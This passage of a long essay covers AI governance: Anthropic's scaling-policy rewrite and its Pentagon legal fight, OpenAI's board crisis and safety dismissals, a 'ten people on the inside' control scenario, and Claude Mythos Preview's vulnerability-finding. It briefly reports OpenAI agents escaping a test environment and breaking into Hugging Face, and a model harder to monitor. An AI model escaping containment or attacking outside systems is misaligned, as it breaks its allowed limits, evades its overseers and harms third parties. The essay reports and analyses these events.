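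Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, sees the change as giving up on hard commitments. He thinks Anthropic will now release models based on arguments it finds reasonable, and he says it had already changed some requirements when they became inconvenient. His reading, like Karnofsky's own account, suggests that Anthropic maintained the promise only while it expected to be able to keep it.

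In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund were rather negative about the change at first, then warmed to it. They think dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may use this as an excuse to weaken their own policies. But they had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. If it had kept the promise and relied on the footnote about careless rivals, it would have had a reason to play down how much risk it was adding. They conclude that it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep a promise nobody will follow.

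They also point out that if the problem is that no company can be careful alone without falling behind, Anthropic ought to campaign harder for regulation than it does. Under Anthropic's founding theory, its influence depends on staying at the frontier, so any precaution that would make it fall behind looks bad for safety as well as for business. That reasoning may be right in a particular case, but Anthropic's staff could use it to reject almost any burdensome precaution.

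### What rivals and lawmakers copied

Anthropic was the first company to publish a policy of this kind, and it says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within a few months. Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have since published one. Some have also installed classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons. Mowshowitz, though critical of the rewrite, agrees that Anthropic got its two main rivals to write frameworks.

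Christiano and ARC Evals, a nonprofit that tests AI models and has since become METR, were developing the idea before Anthropic adopted it. The British government was asking for such policies in 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 sixteen companies promised governments they would publish them. A few competent people clearly started this, but the later companies were responding to governments as well as to Anthropic's example.

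The idea then became law. California's Senate Bill 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act contain similar requirements. Anthropic says this kind of transparency is exactly what it intended its policy to achieve.

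The California law made it mandatory to write and publish a framework, but not to promise to pause. Each company largely decides what its framework requires, and may change the framework if it publishes the change and its reasons. A company that breaks its own framework risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation, which may not deter a frontier developer that could gain far more by being careless. Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, so it can promise more or less than the law requires in its better-known policy.

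Outsiders have little independent evidence on whether companies keep to their frameworks. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its own first year and reported several lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, which sounds right for the delay. The missing techniques matter more, because a test that fails to draw out an ability can make a dangerous model look safe.

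The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, graded seven companies on safety in July 2025 and gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, a C+. Such grades compare companies' general safety work and do not show whether each company has kept its promises.

The 2026 policy gives outsiders more to check. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which also covers some models it uses only internally, and about once a year it hires an outside reviewer to check whether it followed its main procedures. Williams and Freund welcome the reports because no other frontier company explains its decisions this way. They also note that Anthropic sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to redact, and that version 3.0 required outside review of the reports only in narrow circumstances. In April 2026 the company gave its Long-Term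 Benefit Trust, a body meant to be independent of its investors, the power to request such a review. In July it stopped sharing the full reports with all ordinary staff because some of the contents had become too sensitive, and promised instead to show them to at least 200 employees.

### The Pentagon's demand

Anthropic published version 3.0 on 24 February. The same day, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, met Amodei and gave him three days to accept new contract terms. The two events seem unrelated, since Karnofsky had been working on the rewrite for a long time. But in the same week, Anthropic gave up one commitment in version 3.0 and refused to give up another in the contract dispute.

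The armed forces were already using Anthropic's AI model, Claude. The company had loosened its usual terms for national security work but kept two prohibitions. According to the judges' opinion, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), customers could not use Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans". In January, Hegseth ordered his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 26 February, a day before the deadline, Anthropic refused to accept that term.

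President Trump then told federal agencies to sever ties with Anthropic, MeriTalk reports. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a "supply chain risk", and three days later the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days. Contractors also have to keep Claude out of their work for the department. Congress wrote such powers largely to counter foreign sabotage. Lawfare, a legal publication, found only one earlier publicly reported use of them.

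The department also worried that Anthropic might disable its software. On 3 January American forces had captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to press reports that Anthropic itself gave the court, the company raised concerns with the contractor Palantir about its technology's role in the capture. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, wrote that the episode had raised this worry. He also cited the company's ability to change the model's weights and safeguards.

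### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had used two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court. One, section 3252, covers defence contracts, and the challenge to its use went to a federal court in California. The other, from 2018, is broader, and Congress requires such challenges to go to the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit.

In the California case, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 26 March, and on 27 August the court set aside the designation under section 3252. In *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), Axios expected the government to appeal. The government's lawyers quickly told the Washington court that the ruling had no bearing on the other designation, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026).

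The Washington court, however, refused on 8 April to suspend the designation while it considered the case, although it accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm. It weighed having judges manage how the military obtains vital AI against "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" (quoted in *US court refuses to stay Pentagon's 'supply-chain risk' blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The 180-day period for removing Claude ended on 2 September, more than three weeks before the court decided the case, which shows that a company can lose a customer before it learns whether the customer acted lawfully.

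On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the 2018 law covers the risk that anyone may manipulate a product so that it fails to work, even without malice. The majority did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but said the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had told the court that it has no way to switch Claude off remotely. The judges replied that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the military cannot keep using old versions forever.

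The majority also rejected Anthropic's claim that the government had retaliated against it for its speech. It agreed that Anthropic's campaigning on AI safety is protected speech, but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The 2018 law also covers sabotage and maliciously adding unwanted functions, so she concluded that "manipulate" must likewise mean something subversive and deceptive. Anthropic had enforced its limits openly. She warned that under the majority's reading, whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk being treated as a national security threat itself.

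On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. When he wrote on 20 November, the request was apparently still undecided and the designation remained in force.

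### Who should set the terms

Few people would dispute that the Pentagon may buy from another supplier. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that at a hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer said the Pentagon should do so if Claude didn't meet its needs, without attaching a label that damages the company's reputation. The parties disagree about whether a government may also punish a supplier for the terms it offers.

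Anthropic's case is that it stated its limits in advance and the government was free to decline them. Companies routinely restrict how customers may use their products, and a developer may know better than a general where its model is unreliable. Limiting use to what is "lawful" also gives less protection than it seems to. Legislators wrote many surveillance laws when watching a whole population took an enormous staff, so a government with capable AI might lawfully do things no legislature considered.

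The government's case is that voters choose the people who command the armed forces, but they did not elect Amodei. Congress and the courts already limit what soldiers and spies may do. If every supplier added its own limits, private executives would set part of defence policy, and the next executive's limits might be much less appealing. The administration accused Anthropic of trying to dictate military policy, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). The worry about reliability is also serious, because a missile works the same way whatever its maker later thinks of the war, while an AI developer keeps changing its product.

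Lawfare's early analysis found that Claude raised real concerns about the vendor's reliability, but that the designation went beyond what the law allowed. That seems about right as policy, though the appeal court has so far disagreed on the law. If a supplier might interfere with its product during an operation, a government has good reason to remove it from sensitive systems. The government has a much weaker reason to treat an openly stated contract term as sabotage.

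Davidson and colleagues' work on AI-enabled coups supports both sides as well. A developer that refuses to supply mass surveillance makes it slightly harder for a president to seize power. But a military that cannot inspect how a developer trains its models would have trouble ruling out hidden loyalties in them, though the Pentagon did not accuse Anthropic of building any.

### Leverage over rivals, customers and the state

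Anthropic influenced its rivals most where copying it took little money or effort. Publishing a framework takes some staff time, and Anthropic found that it could run its classifiers at a reasonable cost. It does not claim that its promise to pause made any competitor slow down, and it withdrew the promise before having to keep it at great expense. This is roughly what one would expect if companies adopt precautions that barely affect their competitive position and resist those that would set them back.

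Anthropic has had more power over ordinary customers than over the Pentagon. Its classifiers sometimes block harmless requests, and Karnofsky says staff had to deal with complaints and requests for exemptions, among other things. An annoyed customer can ask for an exception or move to a rival. The Pentagon could leave too, but it could also stop its contractors from using the product in their work. Anthropic had treated the Pentagon as a customer with unusual needs, and found that it could use the law against the company.

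By refusing, Anthropic kept its two prohibitions, and it remained one of the leading developers afterwards. It could survive losing a large customer but might not have survived losing its place at the frontier, which may be why it stood firm on the contract and gave way on pausing. However, if another developer accepts "any lawful use", the armed forces can still use that developer's AI in ways Anthropic would not allow with Claude.

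A refusal would have more effect if no other company could supply equally good AI. The government would then have to accept the limits or do without, at least until a competitor caught up. But in that case a few executives really would be deciding what an elected government could do, and the government would have a stronger reason to override them. Congress could settle the matter by writing the two limits into law, which would bind the Pentagon and every supplier. Anthropic can argue for such a law, but a majority in Congress would have to vote for it.

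## OpenAI's board and safety staff

Anthropic's leaders could refuse the Pentagon because they run the company. Most people who worry about safety at an AI developer don't run it, so they have to persuade or overrule the people who do. People at OpenAI have tried both. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, but took him back within days. The company's safety researchers won a promise of a large amount of computing power but apparently got much less, and around the start of October 2026 the company dismissed three of them.

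### November 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that wanted AGI to benefit all of humanity. Frontier models needed more money than donors would give, so in 2019 it set up a company that could take investment, under the nonprofit board's control. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024) traces many of OpenAI's conflicts to this arrangement. The directors had to put the mission ahead of profit, and a majority of them could dismiss the chief executive. Microsoft had invested $13 billion, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024), but had no vote.

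On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman. They were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three outside directors, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. They also removed Greg Brockman as chairman, and he resigned as president. They said little publicly except that Altman had not been consistently candid with them.

Many investors and employees wanted Altman back. Good Morning America recounts that Microsoft announced it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI department, and that it offered jobs to OpenAI's other staff. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever himself, signed a letter threatening to take those jobs unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. On 21 November the directors agreed to rehire Altman, and D'Angelo was the only one of the four who kept a seat. OpenAI announced that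 the new board would include a non-voting observer from Microsoft.

### Why legal power wasn't enough

The board had the right to dismiss Altman. WilmerHale, a law firm that later reviewed the events for OpenAI, found that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion". According to OpenAI, the firm also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", and that the directors had acted quickly, without a full inquiry or warning to the people most affected.

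But the directors could only take away Altman's job. An AI company consists mainly of people who know how to build models and the computers they use. OpenAI's staff could leave, and Microsoft supplied its computers. If the staff had gone, the board would have controlled an almost empty company. Toner reportedly told executives that letting OpenAI collapse could be consistent with its mission. That might have been true if the collapse had slowed the work down, but once Microsoft had made its offer, the staff could have continued the work there with no nonprofit board above them.

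The employees also had money at stake, since they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. And refusing to sign became harder as more of them signed, because an employee who expected nearly everyone to leave had almost no reason to stay, whatever he or she thought of Altman. The 90% signing rate may therefore overstate his support.

The directors gave the staff very little reason to take their side. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Sutskever had been thinking about his concerns for about a year. He had also written the board a memo that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". The board did not publish any of this. Toner later said the directors kept their plan quiet because they expected Altman to undermine them if he found out. They may have been right, but their secrecy left them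 no way to prepare the staff or Microsoft, whose cooperation they needed the next morning.

### Was it about safety?

WilmerHale concluded that the board dismissed Altman because of a loss of trust, not because of concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Altman Returns to Board After Probe Clears Him* (2024). Many people at the time had seen the dismissal as a fight between cautious directors and a chief executive in a hurry.

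Toner herself gave a similar account when she testified by video in 2026, in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, had brought against the company. She said there was "no one single cause", but a pattern of behaviour to do with Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (quoted in Click2Houston, *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk*, 2026). Altman told the same court that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he "was not trying to deceive the board" (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*, 2026).

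Trust is hard to separate from safety here because directors depend on what the chief executive tells them when they judge whether a model is safe. Toner said in a 2024 podcast that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. But the board did not dismiss him to stop a dangerous model. The crisis is therefore better evidence of how employees react to the unexplained dismissal of a popular boss than of how they would react if a board showed them that a model was dangerous and refused to release it.

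### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023, four months before the crisis, OpenAI created a Superalignment team under Sutskever and Jan Leike. The team was to work out within four years how to align a superintelligence. OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had already secured, to use over those four years.

The promise was smaller than it sounded, because it fixed the amount at a fifth of OpenAI's 2023 computing power while the company kept growing. If OpenAI's computing power tripled every year, the promised amount would be about 2% of the total after two years and a quarter of 1% after four.

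Even so, Fortune reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more processors, and Leike said his researchers had sometimes struggled for computing power. Leike and Sutskever resigned that month, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote that the company's safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as quoted in IT Brew's *OpenAI’s new safety board is mostly OpenAI executives* (2024).

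The promise was easy to break because it had no contract or outside auditor behind it, and the company's managers could reassign the people it benefited. It was also becoming more expensive to keep, because processors running safety experiments could not serve ChatGPT's paying customers at the same time. Sutskever had helped win the promise, but after November he was no longer on the board to defend it. Anthropic's promise to pause was similarly weak because the company could withdraw it.

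### Departures and a new structure

Within weeks of losing the Superalignment team, OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee to advise on its most important safety decisions. Morris (2024), in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*, reported that Altman would lead it. Altman left the committee that September, and OpenAI turned it into a board committee with the power to delay releases.

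More safety staff left during the year. Miles Brundage, who advised the company on preparing for AGI, left in October (Meyer 2024, *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*). He left partly because OpenAI limited what he could publish, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. An unnamed former senior employee told Obsolete that at one point Aleksander Mądry was the only person in a safety role with any real power, and the company had since moved him to other work.

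OpenAI has kept reorganising. In 2026 it dissolved a seven-person team that promoted its mission, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. That August its heads of safety and ethics left in the same week, Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports. The Financial Times wrote that the company had also split up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied disbanding it, and told the website TNW that the researchers responsible for each danger all report to its head of safety (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). Spreading safety staff across a company can bring them closer to the products they worry about, but dissolving a team makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the company kept its promises to that team.

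The board came close to losing its legal power too. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a new structure in which the nonprofit would no longer control the business. AI Safety Newsletter's *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring* covers a letter, signed by former employees and others, that asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to prevent this. OpenAI talked to both attorneys general and announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control.

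Under the final terms of October 2025, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the directors of the business. The attorneys general also insisted that the directors consider only the mission, not the shareholders, when deciding safety questions. These rules are stronger than those at most companies.

How the directors will use them is less certain. Bret Taylor chairs both the foundation and the business, and most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. The foundation received about 26% of the shares, so it has much to gain from fast growth. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* puts OpenAI's value at $852 billion in 2026, and even a fifth of that would be about $170 billion. The new rules also cannot prevent the staff from threatening to leave, as they did in 2023.

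### The dismissals of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI seems to have noticed only days afterwards, according to a letter from the Office of Representative Casar. It let METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI risks, examine its internal records. The public learned from their report how large the attack was and how badly the agents had behaved, which outsiders could otherwise have learned only from OpenAI.

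Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation. OpenAI dismissed both of them, along with Jasmine Wang, who helped run its work on formal arguments that a model is safe. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) collects each person's account. Korbak said OpenAI told him orally, but not in writing, that it dismissed him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI told her it dismissed her because she had opened an executive's email.

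NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Balesni wrote that the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and hinted that he had leaked its intellectual property. He denied it and said the stated reasons for the dismissals were a pretext. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that he believes the company dismissed the researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

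The three gave a fuller account in a letter to OpenAI's safety committees. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say the company was still inventing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while Korbak worked on it. They say Balesni had discussed his work with directors and executives, and had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Wang had access to the executive's email because she had needed it for recruiting. She had asked IT to remove the access, and when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes. The three also deny leaking a story about OpenAI's newest model, Astra, to the press.

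OpenAI says it dismissed the researchers for mishandling sensitive information, not for raising concerns. It told NPR that each had broken its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their contact with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo, a research leader praised their work and agreed with their recommendations. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not directly answer when TechCrunch asked which policies they had broken. It also reports no known outside review of either side's account.

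Outsiders cannot settle whether OpenAI or the researchers are right. OpenAI may well have a real complaint. An employee who wants to help an evaluator can still send something he shouldn't, and companies often have legal reasons to say little about a dismissal. But the researchers have given a detailed account, which OpenAI could contradict in detail if it is false.

The effect on other employees depends more on whether they can tell what is allowed than on who is right. Suppose an employee thinks each useful message to an outside evaluator carries a 2% risk of dismissal. Over a 50-message investigation, the risk compounds to 64%, and most people would send fewer messages. The three asked OpenAI for clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety organisations, which would help even if all three dismissals were justified.

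In April 2024, OpenAI had fired two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for alleged leaks, according to Woo and Palazzolo's *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. Aschenbrenner later said that the supposed leak was a safety document he had shared with outside researchers for comment after removing sensitive material. He had also sent the board a memo about poor security. OpenAI denied that it fired him because of his concerns.

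### Ten people in a careless company

In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, imagines how much a few employees could do with even less support. His hypothetical company sometimes talks about the risks of AI but does not take seriously the danger that its systems might turn against it, though ten of its employees do. The company is in a hurry and, like many start-ups, lets people do things without asking much permission.

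The ten have hardly any influence over their bosses. They can only make firing them more trouble for the company than leaving them alone, so anything they introduce has to meet two conditions.

- It must be cheap. Shlegeris sometimes imagines the ten having 3% of the company's computing power.
- It must not burden colleagues. If a precaution makes somebody else's work harder, the company will drop it, so the ten should keep any complicated parts inside their own team.

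Shlegeris thinks such a group could considerably reduce the danger from its company if its members were very thoughtful, and that ten are "much better than zero". Worried people outside the company, who would far outnumber those inside, would also help. If the careless company is well ahead of the rest, he suggests that careful developers behind it should perhaps prioritize research the leader can adopt over making their own systems safer. If several companies are about equally advanced, the ten should concentrate on preventing a disaster at their own company.

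Several readers thought he was too hopeful. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that "approximately zero" useful measures can be taken without making someone else's work harder, because large software systems are complicated and even asking another team for information takes up its time. He allowed that the ten could check records of what the company's AI had already done, which would burden colleagues only a little. Another reader agreed, saying that people who have just got something to work will not risk breaking it without a reason.

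Shah also thought 3% of the computing power was far too high. If the company has 1,000 researchers, ten of them are 1%, and he guessed their share of the computing would be lower still, at 0.3%, because safety work needs less computing than building models does and the company values it less. The commenter who had persuaded Shlegeris to raise his estimate to 3% answered that much of what the ten want to do, such as watching how staff use the models, is easy to justify on other grounds. For a company that spends $20 billion a year on computing, the two estimates come to $600 million and $60 million.

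A third reader pointed out that 3% is probably more than OpenAI's promised 20% would have turned out to be, even though OpenAI claimed to care about safety. The sceptics have the better evidence on this point. But Shah added that the number was not crucial, because people can do useful safety work with 0.3%. His objection to burdening colleagues is more serious, since more money would not remove it.

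Readers also objected that the ten might be ordinary safety researchers, not an especially able group, and Shlegeris's supporters conceded that some of them would need unusual political skill. Other readers worried that the company might keep its teams from sharing information, or might stop hiring people who worry about AI after learning that they cause trouble. Korbak's dismissal illustrates how unsafe the position can be. Working with METR was part of his job, and OpenAI had invited METR in, but by his account that did not protect him.

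### Staying or leaving

Shlegeris usually advises safety researchers not to leave a company that has very few of them. He said most of the people he knew who had left did so because the work was unpleasant and they thought their research would go better elsewhere, and that most had not criticised the company afterwards. Another commenter counted about six who had openly attacked OpenAI's attitude to risk as they left. One former employee said he left because he distrusted the leadership, not because he objected to its safety policies, and that he found it very hard to know what the right policies would be.

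The people who left OpenAI and spoke out have achieved some results. Daniel Kokotajlo resigned in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement never to criticise OpenAI, although he stood to lose shares worth a large part of his family's wealth. OpenAI stopped enforcing these agreements after the press reported on them. In June 2024, current and former employees of frontier developers asked for protection for people who report dangers in "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* reprinted. Senators, including Brian Schatz, soon asked OpenAI about retaliation and independent testing in a letter that the Office of Senator Schatz published. California's Senate Bill 53 now protects some employees who report catastrophic risks.

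A single well-timed resignation can also draw attention to the danger. In September 2026 a researcher left Anthropic, partly because of the Hugging Face break-in, and his warnings reached lawmakers who had paid little attention to the subject. Within days Altman promised outside evaluators more access to OpenAI. He was following Anthropic's example and responding to public anger about the break-in, so the resignation was at most one of several causes.

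The staff who stayed at OpenAI did work that outsiders could not. METR's investigation needed somebody at OpenAI to explain the records. Wang coined the word "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety can catch up, and colleagues across the industry adopted it in July 2026. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a statement asking the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown, in case one becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Korbak and colleagues count 394 signers from OpenAI. OpenAI also endorsed the statement, which is encouraging, though it gave up little by supporting tools that do not yet exist.

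As far as outsiders know, neither the board nor the safety staff has persuaded OpenAI to give up a frontier model. Korbak had worked on why Astra was harder to monitor than earlier models. OpenAI released Astra anyway, and the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked why it had done so despite knowing about the problem.

Whether a worried employee resigns should probably depend on how many others are staying. If a company has fifty capable safety researchers, one who leaves and explains why may do more good than one who stays. If it has three, the first departure removes a third of the people who might notice a danger, and later resignations may get less attention.

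Christiano left OpenAI in 2021, and in September 2026 he joined its nonprofit board and the Safety and Security Committee. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he estimated a 4% risk of an irreversible loss of control over AI within a year and 15% within three, and said that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. If his committee ever blocks an important release, its members will depend on the staff as the directors of 2023 did. They would have some advantages, since they could point to a specific danger and hundreds of employees have already signed a statement about slowing down. But much more money would be at stake, and a rival could still offer everyone a job.

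The greatest power OpenAI's employees have is the threat to leave together, and so far they have used it only to bring back a chief executive. They could use it for safety, but perhaps not for much longer, because the threat would carry little weight if OpenAI could do without its researchers. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80% of its code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and Christiano cites a prediction by OpenAI that AI might be able to do all of the company's research within 18 months.

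## Claude Mythos Preview and the patching of everyone's software

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic's leaders announced Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier model so good at hacking that they would not offer it to the public. They gave it to about fifty organisations so they could repair their software before attackers had a similar model. The organisations soon found more flaws than anyone could fix, and each fix protects only the people who install it.

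### Fifty organisations with a head start

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use, and an exploit is a working method of using it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a model that could, mostly without help, find vulnerabilities and build exploits better than all but the most skilled people. In OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, it found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash any machine just by connecting to it. It also found a flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video. Automated tests had run the flawed line of code five million times without catching it.

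Project Glasswing had eleven named partners besides Anthropic, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. It also included more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use of Mythos Preview. It chose them because so many people depend on their code. When one team fixes a flaw in Windows or Linux, everyone who runs that system gets the fix once they update. Finding a flaw is close to a best-shot problem, in which the result depends on the best single effort, so it suits a competent minority well.

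Anthropic reported that by 22 May the partners had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities. Cloudflare, which handles a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

Early critics objected that nobody outside Anthropic knew how many false alarms the model raised. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) pointed out that if a model produces thousands of them, skilled people still have to sort through the results. Anthropic has since reported that by November, outside security firms had checked 6,376 of its models' findings in open-source software and judged 94% of them real. But the firms gave priority to the findings that looked most serious, and the tens of thousands they hadn't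 checked may include more false alarms.

### How big the advance was

In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The review combines about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits, into one index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

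The advance in finding vulnerabilities is harder to measure. Serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But the organisations were also spending far more on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, a data-transfer program that is among the most heavily checked in the world, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that it did better than the tools the maintainers already had. Epoch AI thinks the model's main advantage in finding vulnerabilities was that it saved experts' time by raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws mattered.

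If that is right, withholding Mythos Preview did little to stop attackers from finding flaws, since they could already do that with public models. It mainly denied them an easier way to turn flaws into attacks.

### From a flaw to a fix

Large companies pay people to repair their software, but volunteers maintain much of the open-source code that everyone relies on. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. By 22 May it had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had fixed 75. Serious flaws took an average of two weeks to fix, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

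The queue has grown since then. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws of all severities in 680 projects and knew of fixes for 629 of them, or 12% (Anthropic, 2026). Some of the reports were recent, and Anthropic had sent 3,225 without an independent check, so some of those are probably wrong. Still, the count covers a year of findings by Mythos Preview and other Claude models, which means only about fifty known fixes a month. Too few experienced people were available to confirm each flaw and write a repair that didn't break something else.

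AI can also help patch vulnerabilities. Companies that used a public Claude model on their own code repaired more than 2,100 of them in three weeks, without having to wait for a volunteer to read a report.

### From a fix to a safe computer

Once developers write a fix, millions of administrators and ordinary users have to install it. Until they do, the fix can make them less safe, because attackers can use it to find the flaw. Firefox's code is public, so an attacker can compare the old version with the new one before users receive the update. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Anthropic puts the median wait for Firefox users at 19 days and notes that businesses can take many more weeks or months.

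Working backwards from a fix to an exploit used to require rare skill. Mythos Preview built working exploits for 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes. Given 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose code is not public, it built 8 exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Mozilla normally keeps its detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix because some people update slowly, according to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). This precaution protects users less if a model can work out the details from the fix.

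Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* measured how quickly organisations dealt with flaws that attackers were already using, which are the most urgent kind.

| Time since the fix came out | Share still unrepaired |
| --- | --- |
| 30 days | 85% |
| 60 days | 47% |
| 180 days | 20% |
| One year | 8% |

The last few machines to be updated matter disproportionately. A company with 1,000 computers that updates 99% of them still has ten through which an intruder might get in. Some of the machines left until last are also the hardest to update, such as a hospital scanner that staff need every day.

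Experts ran into the same difficulty in 2008, after an almost perfectly organised repair. The internet's domain name system turns a name, such as a bank's web address, into the number of the computer to contact. Dan Kaminsky, an American security researcher, found a way to plant false answers in the system, which could send the bank's customers to a thief's copy of its site. The servers that look up names accepted an answer if it carried the right ID number out of 65,536 possibilities, and Kaminsky found a way to keep guessing until he hit it, which could take seconds.

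Sixteen experts met at Microsoft at the end of March 2008 and agreed to fix the flaw by having each server also vary a second number that a forger had to match, which raised the possible combinations to as many as four billion. The group kept the flaw secret for more than three months while rival companies prepared their fixes, which the companies released together on 8 July. Kaminsky asked other researchers not to speculate about the flaw for a month, but one of them guessed it in public after 13 days. A security firm then accidentally published the details, and attack programs appeared within days.

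Kaminsky had put a test on his website. In the first few days, 86% of the people who tried it were using a vulnerable server, and on 24 July, when attack programs were already circulating, 52% of those tested still were. People who run such a test are probably more careful than average. This was also a fairly easy case, because internet providers ran many of the servers, so one administrator could protect thousands of customers.

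Automatic updates extend that advantage to ordinary computers, since the software's maker can install a fix on millions of machines without asking each owner. This lets a few competent people do the work of millions, but their mistakes can also break millions of machines. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, now a Glasswing partner, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Hospitals and factories therefore have some reason to test an update before installing it.

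### How long the restraint lasted

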